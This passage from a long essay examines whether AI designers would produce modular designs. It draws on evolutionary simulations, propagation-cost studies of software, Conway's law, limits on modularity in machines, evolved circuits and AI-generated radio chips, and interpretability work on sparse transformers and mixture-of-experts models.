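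Their simplest example has two connection strengths, *x* and *y*, which should add up to 1. When mutations add to the strengths, populations spread out over all the working pairs, such as 0.3 and 0.7. When mutations multiply the strengths, populations gather near 0 and 1 or near 1 and 0. Multiplying a strength of 0.001 by 1.5 raises it to only 0.0015, so very weak connections tend to stay weak. Mutations that multiply also weaken connections more easily than they restore them. If multiplying by 0.5 and by 1.5 are equally likely, a connection that has been halved must double to recover, and doubling is rarer.

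In a larger model, signals passed through two layers of connections, and the goal was for each signal to affect only its own output. Countless tangled pairs of layers can do this, because the second layer can undo any mixing in the first. Populations evolved such tangled pairs when mutations added to connection strengths. When mutations multiplied connection strengths instead, populations did just as well at the task but kept each signal separate in both layers. If the goal itself wasn't modular, multiplication still produced networks with few connections, but they weren't modular. Friedlander and colleagues note that very strict selection prevented multiplication from producing modules, because populations couldn't explore enough to escape from tangled solutions.

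This shows that two search processes with the same goal and the same final performance can differ greatly in modularity, purely because of the changes they tend to try. The specific rule doesn't carry over to AI, since no designer works by random multiplication. But an AI designer might unintentionally keep its designs modular if it usually adjusted existing connections and rarely added new ones, or make them less modular if it fixed each problem by adding another connection.

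### Whether the modules match the problem

Some AI safety researchers generalize from the work on varying goals, concluding that a system's modularity evolves to match the modularity of its environment. They expect this to hold for trained neural networks as well as organisms, so they expect that people who know the environment will be able to interpret a network's modules. They accept that connection costs may explain much of the brain's modularity, but doubt that they explain modularity in biology generally. They also say the idea still needs a more formal and general model.

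Several results fit this view. In Kashtan and colleagues' model, the modules that evolve exactly match the groups of inputs and outputs that vary together in the goals. Kashtan, summarising his doctoral thesis, writes that organisms learn "the shared subgoals common to different environments". This can prepare them for goals they haven't met. In the simulations in *Facilitated Variation*, the evolved genomes contained information about past goals, which helped them adapt to new goals of the same kind.

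However, a modular problem isn't enough to produce a modular solution. The goal (X XOR Y) AND (Z XOR W) divides into parts, but evolution still produced non-modular circuits when that goal stayed fixed. Networks can also become more modular on a task that doesn't divide into parts. Clune and colleagues tested this by having networks report whether any four of the eight pixels were on. Connection costs still made the networks more modular, though less so than on the task that did divide. Those modules might not each correspond to a separate subproblem.

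This affects whether people could understand modular designs made by an AI. Kashtan and Alon recognised the XOR modules because they had built the goals out of XORs, which engineers already have a name and a standard circuit for. If the demands on an AI designer varied in ways that people had never noticed, the AI could well produce modules that people have no words for.

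## Measurements of software and machines built by people

Researchers have measured software and hardware and found that products of similar complexity differ noticeably in how modular they are. Engineers' working memory alone can't explain these differences, because its capacity is much the same from one company to another.

### Tracing how far a change could reach

A design structure matrix is a table showing which parts of a system depend on which others. It has a row and a column for every part, and a 1 means the part in the row depends on the part in the column. A program can fill in the table for software by reading the source code, but for a machine, somebody has to take it apart and fill in the table by hand.

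This example comes from *Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures* (MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak, 2012). We can think of the six parts as source files, the separate documents that make up a program's code. File A depends on file B if A calls a function in B.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | – | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
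| **C** | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **D** | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| **E** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 1 |
| **F** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

A doesn't call F, but a change to F might affect E, then C, then A. Multiplying the matrix by itself finds all the two-step chains, like the one from A to E, and multiplying again finds the three-step chains. MacCormack and colleagues combine the results into a table of every direct and indirect dependency, in which each file also depends on itself. A depends on six files, B on two, C on three, D on one, E on two and F on one, so 15 of the 36 cells, or 42%, are filled. This percentage is the system's propagation cost, the average share of the system that a change to a randomly chosen file could affect.

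The pattern of dependencies can matter more than their number. If F also called a function in A, A, C, E and F would form a loop, and each would depend on all six files. That one call would raise the propagation cost from 42% to 75%.

### Linux, Mozilla and five kinds of software

In an earlier paper, *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* (2006), the same three researchers used these matrices to compare Linux, an operating system written largely by volunteers, with Mozilla, a web browser that began as a company's proprietary product. The first version of Mozilla was less modular than Linux. Its developers then redesigned it to be more modular, and the new version surpassed Linux. Human working memory had not improved between the two versions, so the developers could presumably have built a more modular browser from the start.

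A browser and an operating system do different jobs, which might account for some of the difference, so for the 2012 study MacCormack and colleagues looked for pairs of products that did the same job. One product in each pair came from a loosely organised group whose many contributors worked for different employers and had no formal authority over one another. The other came from a small team, usually at one company and in one place. For example, GnuCash, a personal finance program, had 138 contributors in about 27 countries, while a "handful" of programmers at a single site wrote its counterpart, MyBooks.

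| Type of product | Propagation cost, loosely organised group | Propagation cost, tightly organised team |
|---|---|---|
| Personal finance | 7.7% (GnuCash) | 47.1% (MyBooks) |
| Word processor | 8.3% (AbiWord) | 41.8% (StarWriter) |
| Spreadsheet | 23.6% (Gnumeric) | 54.3% (StarCalc) |
| Operating system | 7.2% (Linux) | 22.6% (Solaris) |
| Operating system of similar size | 7.2% (an version of Linux with fewer files) | 24.8% (XNU) |
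| Database | 11.3% (MySQL) | 43.2% (Berkeley DB) |

The tightly organised team's product had the higher propagation cost in every pair. The paper's abstract reports a difference of up to a factor of eight, but the largest ratio within a pair is about six. StarCalc had fewer direct dependencies for its size than Gnumeric, but they formed longer or more tangled chains. Only a few people who worked closely together wrote Berkeley DB, although its owners distributed it under an open-source licence. Its high propagation cost suggests that an open-source licence isn't enough to make software modular.

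Propagation cost measures what a change could affect, which may be far more than it does affect. If one file calls another only to get today's date, hardly any change to the second file will matter to the first, yet the call counts in full. The measure also leaves out files that are coupled because they use the same data.

Even so, people often seem to build systems with far more interactions than they can hold in mind. A change to one StarCalc file could affect about 290 of the program's 532 files, and a change to one Solaris file could affect more than 2,400. MacCormack and colleagues report that managers at commercial firms nearly always believe their designs are highly modular, because indirect dependencies are hard to see. People may be avoiding the coupling they notice while the rest builds up. If so, a designer who could follow long chains of dependencies might produce more modular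 software than people do.

### What else differed between the teams

These results count against the idea that memory alone sets the degree of modularity, but they don't show what does. MacCormack and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that programmers who share an office can easily ask how a colleague's code works and then rely on its details, whereas volunteers who never meet make fewer connections between their modules. The other is that designers may choose different structures on purpose, because a company competes on speed and features, while a volunteer project needs newcomers to contribute without understanding the whole program.

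The second explanation partly depends on cognitive limits. A volunteer with a few free evenings can learn only a small part of a large program, so a project that relies on hundreds of volunteers needs small, separate parts. An AI agent that could take in the whole program quickly would need such parts less. The matched pairs therefore don't rule out that memory matters a great deal in combination with the way people organise their work.

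Volunteers also choose which projects to join. If they avoid tangled programs, successful open-source software will be modular even if volunteers do nothing to make it so. The study included only successful projects with more than 300 files, so it would have missed any tangled ones that failed to attract contributors.

The products' ages could also explain some of the difference, because open-source projects often start after a type of product is well established, and their developers can learn from earlier products. The version of MyBooks in the study dates from the early 1990s, while the GnuCash project began in 1997. But age is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because Linux and Solaris appeared at about the same time and both drew on the older Unix system, yet Linux had about a third of Solaris's propagation cost.

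With so few pairs, one unusual company could also have a large influence. If each pair had an even chance of going either way, all five would favour the loosely organised group about 3% of the time. This assumes the pairs are independent, but StarWriter and StarCalc both came from one company's office suite.

Gnumeric, the least modular open-source product, shows how hard it is to tell cause from effect. One person made almost 40% of its changes and the top four contributors made about 70%, compared with less than 25% for the top four in Apache, an open-source web server with a propagation cost below 1%. MacCormack and colleagues conclude that Gnumeric's developers were really a tightly organised team, which fits their hypothesis. But the number of people contributing to Gnumeric each year fell from more than 50 to between 10 and 15, and the researchers acknowledge that its tangled code may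 have driven people away. Spreadsheets may also be harder to divide than other programs, since StarCalc, another spreadsheet, had the highest propagation cost of all the products.

### Conway's law

The 2012 study tested an idea that Melvin Conway proposed in 1968, now known as Conway's law. It holds that the structure of any system an organization designs will be "a copy of the organization's communication structure". Management researchers call a similar idea the mirroring hypothesis.

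MacCormack and colleagues cite a study of a single jet engine project in which the teams that talked to each other tended to be those whose parts had important interfaces. In a software project, programmers finished tasks sooner when their communication matched the dependencies in the code. But a company could match communication to design by organising its teams around a design it had already chosen. The history of photolithography equipment, which prints circuits onto chips, is better evidence that organisations shape designs. Leading firms repeatedly lost their position when a new generation of machines linked the components in a new way. Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark attributed this to the firms' habits and divisions of work, which still reflected the old design.

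Conway's claim that the copying was inevitable seems too strong. Burton and Galvin, in *When do product architectures mirror organisational architectures?*, describe the support for mirroring as "significant but mixed". In *Beyond the "Mirroring" Hypothesis*, a study of 100 components and supply relationships at three air-conditioning firms, the firms shared less information with suppliers of loosely coupled components, as the hypothesis predicts, but this result applied to components whose place in the design was stable. Leo (2022), in *Breaking Mirror for the Customers*, proposes that some firms use a modular, industry-standard design but remain integrated because their customers demand high performance or reliability. *Towards a Reverse Mirroring Hypothesis* suggests that firms sometimes choose a product's structure to suit the organisation they want to have.

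Mozilla's redesign also shows that developers can deliberately change a structure they inherited. Conway's law is probably a strong tendency. If it also applies to AI designers, the modularity of their software will depend on how many agents work on it, how they communicate, and how much each agent can remember.

### Linux and a bacterium

Linux looks less modular when compared with a living cell. *Comparing genomes to computer operating systems* (2010) compares the Linux call graph, a map of which functions call which, with the network of genes that switch one another on and off in the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Both networks are hierarchies, but in the bacterium a few genes at the top control many at the bottom, while in Linux many functions at the upper levels call a small set of general-purpose functions at the bottom.

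The science writer Carl Zimmer reports in *Linux Versus E. coli* (2010) that genes that control other genes make up less than 5% of the bacterium's network, while more than 80% of the functions in Linux call others. A module here is roughly everything that one top-level gene or function controls. About 5% of the bacterium's modules overlap, compared with about 80% of those in Linux.

This is consistent with Linux's low propagation cost. Suppose a program has 1,000 files, and ten of them contain basic functions that all the others call. Those ten files add only about one percentage point to the propagation cost, but they make every module overlap with every other. Whether Linux counts as modular therefore depends on whether we treat shared functions as a connection between the parts that use them.

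Sharing functions between modules saves programmers work, but it also lets a fault in one function affect many modules. Linux's programmers deal with this by continually adjusting the shared functions, and they have heavily rewritten many of the oldest ones. Evolution can't make coordinated repairs like these. A random mutation in a gene that many processes relied on would usually be harmful, so natural selection favours bacteria whose modules are more separate. For the same reason, the bacterium's oldest genes have changed little.

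In this comparison, the process without a mind produced more separate modules than the human designers did. People accepted more coupling because they could manage its effects. A more capable AI designer might accept even more coupling, since it could check every use of a shared function before changing it. But it might also have less need to share functions if it could write new ones with almost no effort.

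A comparison of one bacterium with one operating system is limited evidence. Zimmer says researchers had mapped 1,378 interactions among the bacterium's genes, and any they had missed could connect modules that now look separate. He also notes that a typical human gene has many switches, so the human network might turn out to look more like Linux.

### Power and the limits to modularity in machines

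The differences between software products mostly reflect choices, but machine designers often have less choice. Whitney argues that the power a system carries limits how modular it can be. A computer chip processes signals, using electricity only to represent ones and zeros, whereas a car's transmission exists to deliver power, 50 kilowatts or more.

Low power makes it easy to stop errors from spreading. A chip that runs at five volts can treat anything below half a volt as a zero, so a slightly wrong voltage doesn't affect the next component. Designers can't discard a machine's vibration or heat this way. Whitney says the rotor of a jet engine will explode unless its balance is accurate to within about 0.01%.

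Low power also lets components behave the same way wherever a designer puts them. Each part of a chip draws almost no power from the part before it. A propeller, by contrast, loads the turbine that drives it, so the turbine behaves differently when the two are connected. Whitney estimates that isolating them as well as the parts of a chip would require a turbine the size of a house driving a propeller the size of a small cooling fan. Engineers instead have to design the two to suit each other.

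Interfaces are also harder to standardize when they carry a lot of power. The pins that connect a disk drive to a computer are much larger than their signals require, so manufacturers can give them a standard shape without losing performance. A high-power joint has no such spare capacity, and any extra material makes the machine heavier. Designers therefore make the case of an automatic transmission carry the driving load, hold the fluid, reduce noise, keep the gears and shafts in position and support part of the suspension.

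Whitney's argument explains a difference between chips and transmissions that bounded cognition can't, since the designers of both have the same kind of memory. An AI designer would face the same physics, but low power allows chips to be modular without requiring it. Whitney says that until about 1980, chip designers could shape individual devices to fit the available space. They later switched to assembling standard devices on a grid, which uses space less efficiently, because designing the devices and the system together would have made complex chips far too slow to design. Because this is a limit on design effort, a more capable designer might be able to return to the older method and fit more onto each chip.

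### Products that have to be small or light

In *Tradeoff Between Modularity and Performance for Engineered Systems and Products*, Hölttä, Suh and de Weck (2005) tested whether limits on weight, space and power make products more integral, as Whitney argues. They took apart a desk phone, a mobile phone, a desktop computer and a laptop, all from 1996 to 2000, and made a design structure matrix for each. *Are Modular Products Larger Than Integral Products?* (Celona, Embry-Pelrine and Hölttä-Otto, 2007) reports how much of the space inside the same products was in use.

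| Product | Functions per component | Density of connections between modules | Share of volume in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk phone | 4.07 | 0.13 | 61% |
| Mobile phone | 4.64 | 0.25 | 90% |
| Desktop computer | 4.43 | 0.03 | 18% |
| Laptop | 6.00 | 0.15 | 90% |

The portable product in each pair was more integral, with more functions per component and denser connections between modules. But most of these connections ran through one part, the motherboard in the laptop and the upper half of the case in the mobile phone.

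Two pairs is a small sample, and the result depends somewhat on the measure of modularity. Hölttä and colleagues' score was also lower for the portable products, but their model of a fully modular product was a chain of seven parts, each connected only to its neighbours. Such a chain has no clusters of strongly connected parts, so the score may measure how evenly the connections are spread. When Celona and colleagues added two more pairs, one of them a Walkman and a larger cassette player, their two measures gave different answers about which of these two players was more modular.

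Celona and colleagues also doubt that modular products have to be large. To measure the empty space in the smaller products, they filled it with modelling compound and measured the compound's volume. A standalone CD player used 19% of its volume, compared with 76% for a portable one. They attribute this partly to the market, because a standalone player had to match the width of other stereo equipment. Its size is therefore weak evidence of how much space its modules needed, and even weaker evidence about its designers' memories.

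Hölttä and colleagues use an aircraft to show what an integral design can gain. In a conventional airliner, the wings provide lift, a tube holds the passengers and cargo, and the tail helps control the plane. Boeing's blended wing body merges these parts into one shape that contributes to all three functions. Boeing compared its concept with a version of the Airbus A3XX, which became the A380. Both designs would carry about 480 passengers for about 8,700 nautical miles. Boeing projected that the blended aircraft would weigh 19% less when empty and 18% less at takeoff, need 19% less thrust and burn 32% less fuel per seat.

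The blended design is harder to adapt when an airline wants a different size. A manufacturer can lengthen a conventional airliner's tube and keep much of the wing and tail. In the blended design the cabin is part of the wing, so enlarging it also changes the lift and the controls, which reduces the design's option value. A designer with a larger working memory could work out the necessary changes sooner, but Whitney points out that changing one part of an integral system means rebuilding and retesting the whole system.

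## Hardware and neural networks produced by automated search

In *Search versus design*, Flint distinguishes two ways of engineering something. In search, people write a scoring rule, and a program repeatedly builds candidates and keeps those that score well. In design, people also build and test, but they regularly stop to reorganise what they have. For example, a programmer with a long function that works will split it into pieces and describe what each one does. Flint calls this step factorization. It gives each part a simple, accurate description, which the programmer can remember instead of how the part works.

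Flint argues that search, which lacks this step, will nearly always produce integral designs that people can't understand. Well-organised designs are so rare that a search that started from one would soon drift away from it, as Kashtan and Alon's modular circuits did once the goal stopped changing. He gives the example of a neural network trained to sort lists of numbers. However many lists it has sorted correctly, there are always longer lists and larger numbers that nobody has tried. If lives depended on the network, people would want to examine its internal workings to see why it works.

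The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whose work Flint discusses, is more hopeful that legible designs exist. A finite set of examples can't single out one best model, so many models will score almost equally well, and some are probably simple enough to understand. But a search that selects only for score would find one of these only by luck.

### A circuit evolved on a real chip

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, describes using a search to design hardware with almost no restrictions. He used a chip whose cells a computer can rewire, and evolved circuits in a corner of it measuring ten cells by ten. Each cell computes a simple function of signals from its neighbours, and 1,800 bits set the functions and connections of all 100 cells. The circuit had to distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000, giving a steady 5 volts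 for one and 0 volts for the other, which many people thought was impossible. A clock would have made the task easy, but the circuit had none, and its cells respond within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the faster tone lasts about 100,000 nanoseconds.

The program kept a population of 50 circuits and tested each one on the real chip for five seconds per generation. It scored each circuit by the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones, so even a tiny improvement counted. Earlier attempts, which scored only whether the output was above or below a threshold, had failed. As in Simon's safe example, the search needed feedback on partial progress. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit worked perfectly. The full run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

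Thompson then tried to work out which cells the circuit was using. He traced every path of wires that led to the output, which ruled out about half of them. Next he held cells at a constant value, one after another, and checked whether the circuit still worked. Only 32 cells mattered, but some of those had no path of wires to the output. Holding one of these constant badly disrupted the circuit, even though no other cell received the result it computed. Thompson suspected such cells affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic fields, but he did not establish which.

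Some cells in one corner had effects too small for the automatic test to detect, but holding all of them constant did noticeable harm. Thompson had to watch an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time to find them. Measures such as *Q* and propagation cost would not have detected this coupling, because they count only the connections in a diagram. If an AI designer exploited physical effects in the same way, people would have to experiment on its hardware to judge how modular it was.

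Thompson also explains why people don't design circuits like this. A designer working on paper would need equations for the interactions of every piece of metal and silicon in the circuit, and would have to consider them all at every stage. Designers therefore break a system into parts they can understand separately, restrict how the parts interact, and repeat this at higher levels. This is close to the bounded-cognition explanation, but the obstacle is the amount of calculation as well as the limits of human memory. Evolution needed no equations because it tested each candidate on the chip itself. A designer with a huge memory would still have to do the calculation or run the tests.

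The circuit worked well only in conditions like those in which it had evolved. It was perfect over a 10°C range but made mistakes outside it, when Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows. When he moved the population to another part of the same chip, the best circuit's score fell by about 7%. Another member of the population was within 0.1% of perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

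Ordinary digital circuits avoid this problem because, as Whitney points out, they ignore small differences in voltage. The makers of Thompson's chip had intended its cells to work that way, but the score did not reward circuits for doing so. A manufacturer that sells a million copies of a chip needs a design that works on every copy and on hot days. That gives any designer a reason to limit stray interactions, however much it can remember. Thompson proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages. This should discourage circuits from relying on the quirks of one chip, though it might not divide them into modules. The lack of modules did not surprise him, since the 1,800-bit encoding of a circuit did not favour them.

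### Radio chips that look like QR codes

Engineers now use a similar search to design commercial types of chip. The radio chips in phones and car radars contain passives, metal structures that filter, combine or match signals without amplifying them. Engineers traditionally start with a familiar shape, such as a spiral, and adjust its dimensions. Emir Ali Karahan, Zheng Liu, Aggraj Gupta and colleagues, at Princeton and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, instead divided the available area into a grid of small squares and used a program to select which to fill with metal.

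*Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways*, a news report on their work, says that the researchers trained neural networks to predict how any pattern of squares would behave, which is much faster than simulating the physics. They then ran an evolutionary search, with 4,000 patterns at a time, for one whose predicted behaviour was close to the target. The grids ranged from 10 by 10 to 25 by 25 squares. A structure 0.3 millimetres across took about six minutes to design, compared with 21 days by traditional methods. The researchers had a handful of the designs manufactured, and these performed much as predicted.

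One of the researchers, Uday Khankhoje, said the devices "ran counter to the usual rules of thumb and human intuition". In an article for *IEEE Spectrum*, Kaushik Sengupta, an engineer at Princeton, compared one amplifier's layout to a QR code. The prototypes surpassed the best existing silicon circuits in bandwidth, power and efficiency, according to Boing Boing's summary of the article, *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*.

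Zhou and Sengupta (2026), in *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?*, write that researchers have hardly studied how these structures work. If a structure misses its target, or manufacturing changes its performance, engineers have no established way to find out what went wrong. Flint would expect this. The structures are also stronger evidence than Thompson's circuit that integral designs can be useful, because they worked after manufacture and not only on the equipment that produced them.

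The price of space on a chip gives any designer a reason to pack functions together. USC Viterbi's *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (2026) describes work by a researcher named Chenna, who puts the price at $5,000 to $200,000 per square millimetre, so the space for a structure 0.3 millimetres across costs $450 to $18,000. The earlier Princeton designs used a single layer of metal, although a modern chip can have up to two dozen. Chenna's algorithms use several, which is a large part of why his chips are smaller and perform better.

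### Who drew the boundaries

The searches could vary the design only within boundaries that people had set. In *Deep Learning-Driven Black-Box Doherty Power Amplifier with Pixelated Output Combiner* (2026), the search designed only the combiner, which joins the outputs of the amplifier's main and auxiliary sections. It laid out the combiner on a grid of 15 by 15 squares. People had already chosen the type of amplifier and fixed the combiner's three connection points at the middle of three edges. The combiner is therefore a module with an interface that people specified, and only its inside is integral.

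Even this small grid allows 2²²⁵ patterns, or about 5 × 10⁶⁷. Searching two such grids together would square that number. An evolutionary search tries only a tiny fraction of the patterns, so the work would grow much more slowly, but there would still be a strong reason to search the grids separately if possible. Simon's argument from search therefore applies even to a computer that can easily store all 225 squares.

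Later methods handle larger parts of a design at once, but they still divide the work. In *End-to-end RFIC Topology Synthesis and Design combining Reinforcement learning and Inverse Design* (2025), one program chooses and arranges a chip's circuits, and another generates the metal structures that link them, even though the paper describes the two as strongly coupled. It reports designs that are "often non-traditional and non-intuitive" but can avoid many of the trade-offs in familiar ones. Nvidia also uses AI at separate stages of chip design. According to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*, one system lays out a chip's building blocks, while another stage covers arithmetic circuits such as adders. These examples can't show whether an automated search would have divided the whole chip into the same parts, because people made that division beforehand.

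Even within the grid, a search can have too much freedom. *Inverse Design of Electromagnetic Structures via Local Geometry Parameterization* (2026) notes that arbitrary changes to squares can break connections or violate manufacturing rules, particularly when there are several layers of metal. One earlier method that flipped squares independently found competitive designs within 250 to 500 simulations, but each design took 6 to 10 hours, and the program had to repair connections broken by its flips. The paper instead represents a layout as many adjustable settings, each of which affects one part of the structure. The parts still influence one another electrically, but changing the shape of one no longer damages the shape of another. A search can thus benefit from some modularity in how it describes a design, even if the finished design looks integral.

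Engineers can also ask for a legible layout, though it may perform less well. The trade magazine Electronics For You describes a framework that lets them balance the performance of a radio chip against how easy the chip is to interpret, with highly unconventional layouts at one extreme.

### Reading a layout afterwards

Flint thinks it is much harder to find a simple account of a finished design than to develop the design and the account together. Zhou and Sengupta tested whether a language model could do the harder task. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 a text version of each layout, with one symbol for metal and another for empty space, and disabled all its tools. The model had to describe the layout as a circuit of familiar components, such as capacitors and inductors, and predict how it would respond to signals between 20 and 100 gigahertz.

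The model traced the main connections correctly in all 22 layouts, though it missed one isolated square of metal. On the eight layouts made by evolutionary search, its predictions had an average error of 0.30, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst. Guessing the same standard value every time would have given an error of 0.76. The model tended to place features at frequencies about 16% too low, and it misjudged the intended frequency of all five layouts designed for 40 gigahertz. Most of the error came from the circuits it proposed rather than its arithmetic.

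A harder test was to repair seven layouts that had failed to meet their specifications. The model could change up to 12 of the 324 squares in each, and was given a physical simulation of each of five attempts. It improved all seven and brought five within specification. In one layout, it identified a large metal plate connected only to the ground. It changed two squares to disconnect the plate from the ground and join it to the signal path, where it would store charge usefully. The model predicted that the signal loss would fall from 0.80 to 0.42 decibels, and the simulation gave 0.46.

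So at least some products of search have a fairly simple explanation, even though nobody had tried to give them one. Zhou and Sengupta did not compare the repairs with an equal number of random or automated edits, so we can't tell how much the model's understanding contributed to them. The model's accurate prediction for the metal plate is better evidence, because a lucky edit wouldn't explain it. Even an imperfect explanation can be useful, since an engineer who knows which piece of metal acts as a capacitor knows where to start looking for a fault.

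Five other layouts were unoptimised random patterns. The model's predictions were more accurate for these, with an average error of 0.15. Evidently it could divide a layout into components whether or not anything had organised it that way. Many of the components probably come from physics, since a wide patch of metal above a ground layer stores charge however it got there. This recalls Simon's question of whether hierarchy is in the system or in the observer. Finding modules in a layout therefore doesn't show that the search created them.

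Zhou and Sengupta also didn't check whether human engineers could follow the model's accounts, though the components have standard names. A reading took about 16 minutes and cost $2.20. If such accounts prove reliable, people may be able to understand some integral designs by having an AI explain them, and legibility would then depend less on modularity. Neural networks seem to be harder to explain this way. Zhou and Sengupta cite an audit by N. S. Ahmed, who gave the same model the connection strengths of small image-recognising networks. The model seemed to rely on calculations with the first and last layers and on its knowledge of familiar datasets, rather than tracing what happened between those layers.

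### Clusters and circuits in trained networks

Training a neural network is a search. A program repeatedly adjusts the network's weights (the strengths of its connections) to reduce its errors, and nobody chooses which neurons should work together.

Daniel Filan and colleagues measured whether modules form anyway in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021). They treated the neurons as points joined by links whose strengths were the sizes of the weights, ignoring whether these were positive or negative. A program then divided the neurons into groups so as to make a quantity called the normalized cut as small as possible:

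n-cut = Σ (strength of the links leaving group *i*) / (total link strength of the neurons in group *i*).

Suppose the neurons in each of two groups have links with a total strength of 100, of which 10 cross to the other group. The n-cut is 10/100 + 10/100 = 0.2. If the links were placed without regard to the grouping, about half would cross and the n-cut would be about 1. Filan and colleagues compared each trained network with random networks with the same collection of weights. The trained networks were often easier to divide into groups, though not always.

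That suggests that training can create some modularity without being designed to, but the score doesn't show what a group of neurons does. The score also counts two neurons as strongly linked even if the network never uses both at once. Researchers have since put more effort into finding circuits, which are small sets of neurons and connections that together carry out a particular task.

Ordinary networks make this difficult because almost every neuron connects to many others and takes part in many tasks. In the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues dealt with this by limiting the connections during training. They trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, keeping gradually fewer as training went on. The sparsest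 models kept about one weight in a thousand.

Gao and colleagues then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right kind of quotation mark to end a piece of text. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its error below a fixed level. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models that predicted code equally well overall. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, which confirmed that the model was using it.

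The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections, and people can follow it about as easily as a short program. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later part of the model uses the first neuron to find the mark and the second to copy its type.

Another circuit determines how deeply lists are nested inside other lists. It averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause a mistake, and it did. Long lists caused the same mistake in ordinary models of similar ability. An account that predicts a new failure is more convincing than one that only describes known behaviour.

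These circuits are understandable but less clearly modular. The quotation-mark circuit uses nine of its main components' 41 connections. The other 32 link those components to parts of the model that do other things. In the list circuit, six components have 283 connections. Gao and colleagues could understand each circuit after isolating it for one task, but they doubted that people could trace the list circuit without examples of the task. Some components still served several purposes, especially in circuits for harder tasks.

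*Weight-sparse transformers* also reports that its legible, sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Making a model of a given size sparser made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making it larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improved both, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep models legible beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think models of this kind are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. They chose three simple-looking circuits, and analysing each one took roughly a day of a researcher's work.

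In Clune and colleagues' simulations, by contrast, discouraging connections did not worsen performance. One reason for the difference may be that their networks were tiny and their task divided neatly in two. Another is that today's processors are built for large blocks of numbers, so zeros scattered among the weights save them little work. Developers therefore save much less by removing connections than makers of chips or cables do.

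Later work supports the link between sparsity and legibility. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in such models can each be explained separately, which is not true of ordinary models. Gao and colleagues have also tried linking a sparse model to an ordinary one, so that people could use the sparse model to study the ordinary one. When they altered the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and transferred the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A similar experiment on when a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

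### One picture from two networks

Sparse and ordinary models differ in what they can do with the same amount of computation, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of their structure. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley, 2025) compared networks with exactly the same output. Each network takes the position of a point and returns the colour there, so running it on every point draws one picture. The researchers could also draw each internal neuron's response as an image to see how the network built up the picture.

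One set of networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked, with no fixed target. One of the pictures was a skull, and Kumar and colleagues trained another network in the conventional way to reproduce it. The pictures matched, but the networks produced them very differently. The bred network built the skull from parts that each had a recognisable role. In the trained network, the researchers found the same idea split among several disconnected groups of neurons, while features that should have been independent affected one another. They compare this to spaghetti code full of copied passages. Changing individual weights was also much more likely to produce a sensible variation of the picture in the bred networks than in the trained one.

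This is a problem for Flint's claim in its strongest form. Picbreeder was a search, and its users were choosing pictures rather than tidy networks, yet it produced something close to a modular design. Both networks did the same task, so the difference must come from something about the process.

Kumar and colleagues think the important difference is the lack of a fixed target, and expect evolution towards a single target to produce tangled networks too. That agrees with the simulations in which a fixed goal led to tangled circuits. But the comparison can't separate the effect of the target from the effects of other differences between the two processes. Picbreeder's networks started small and grew by adding neurons, while conventional training adjusts a network whose layout is fixed from the start. People also tend to like pictures with symmetry and repeated shapes, which a network can draw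 efficiently by reusing its parts.

Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that large language models may have the same internal disorder, and that it may limit how well they learn and generalise. A network that draws one skull is a very simple stand-in for a language model, which trains on an enormous variety of text and so has a much broader target.

### Experts as modules

Mixture-of-experts language models have boundaries built in. Many of their layers contain separate subnetworks, called experts, and a small component called a router chooses a few of them for each word or piece of a word. Experts in the same layer have no direct connections to one another, so the wiring of these models is more modular than that of ordinary language models.

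When researchers at Mistral examined their mixture-of-experts model Mixtral in 2024, they found no obvious pattern of experts specializing in subjects such as biology or law. Such a pattern would have let people learn a lot about the model by listing its experts. The router distributed biology abstracts, philosophy papers and technical papers among the experts in very similar ways. It was more consistent about form, and often sent the indentation in computer code, for example, to the same experts.

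Developers use experts mainly to save computation, since the model runs only a few of them at a time. They usually train the router so that the experts are used about equally. Some topics come up more often than others, so this balancing discourages a neat division by subject. As with Parnas's programs, the placement of the boundaries matters, and boundaries that divide the work evenly may not separate one idea from another.

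Each expert is also a dense network, with almost no zero weights, so its insides are as hard to interpret as those of an ordinary model. The division into experts may still help a little, because Gao and colleagues suggest that using only some experts at a time could reduce the overlap between different computations. They would also like to try sparse experts. If that works, the legibility will come from limiting connections at both levels, not from the experts' boundaries alone.

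### A designer that can explain its parts

Flint wrote in his essay that people had automated search but not design. Language models have since made that less true. *TACS-RF* (Nagulu, 2026) describes an AI agent that used standard engineering software to design a radio transmitter operating at 240 to 251 gigahertz. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on an oscillator, power drivers, a frequency doubler, an antenna and the networks that match one stage to the next. A radio engineer would recognise each of these blocks, unlike the layouts that look like QR codes.

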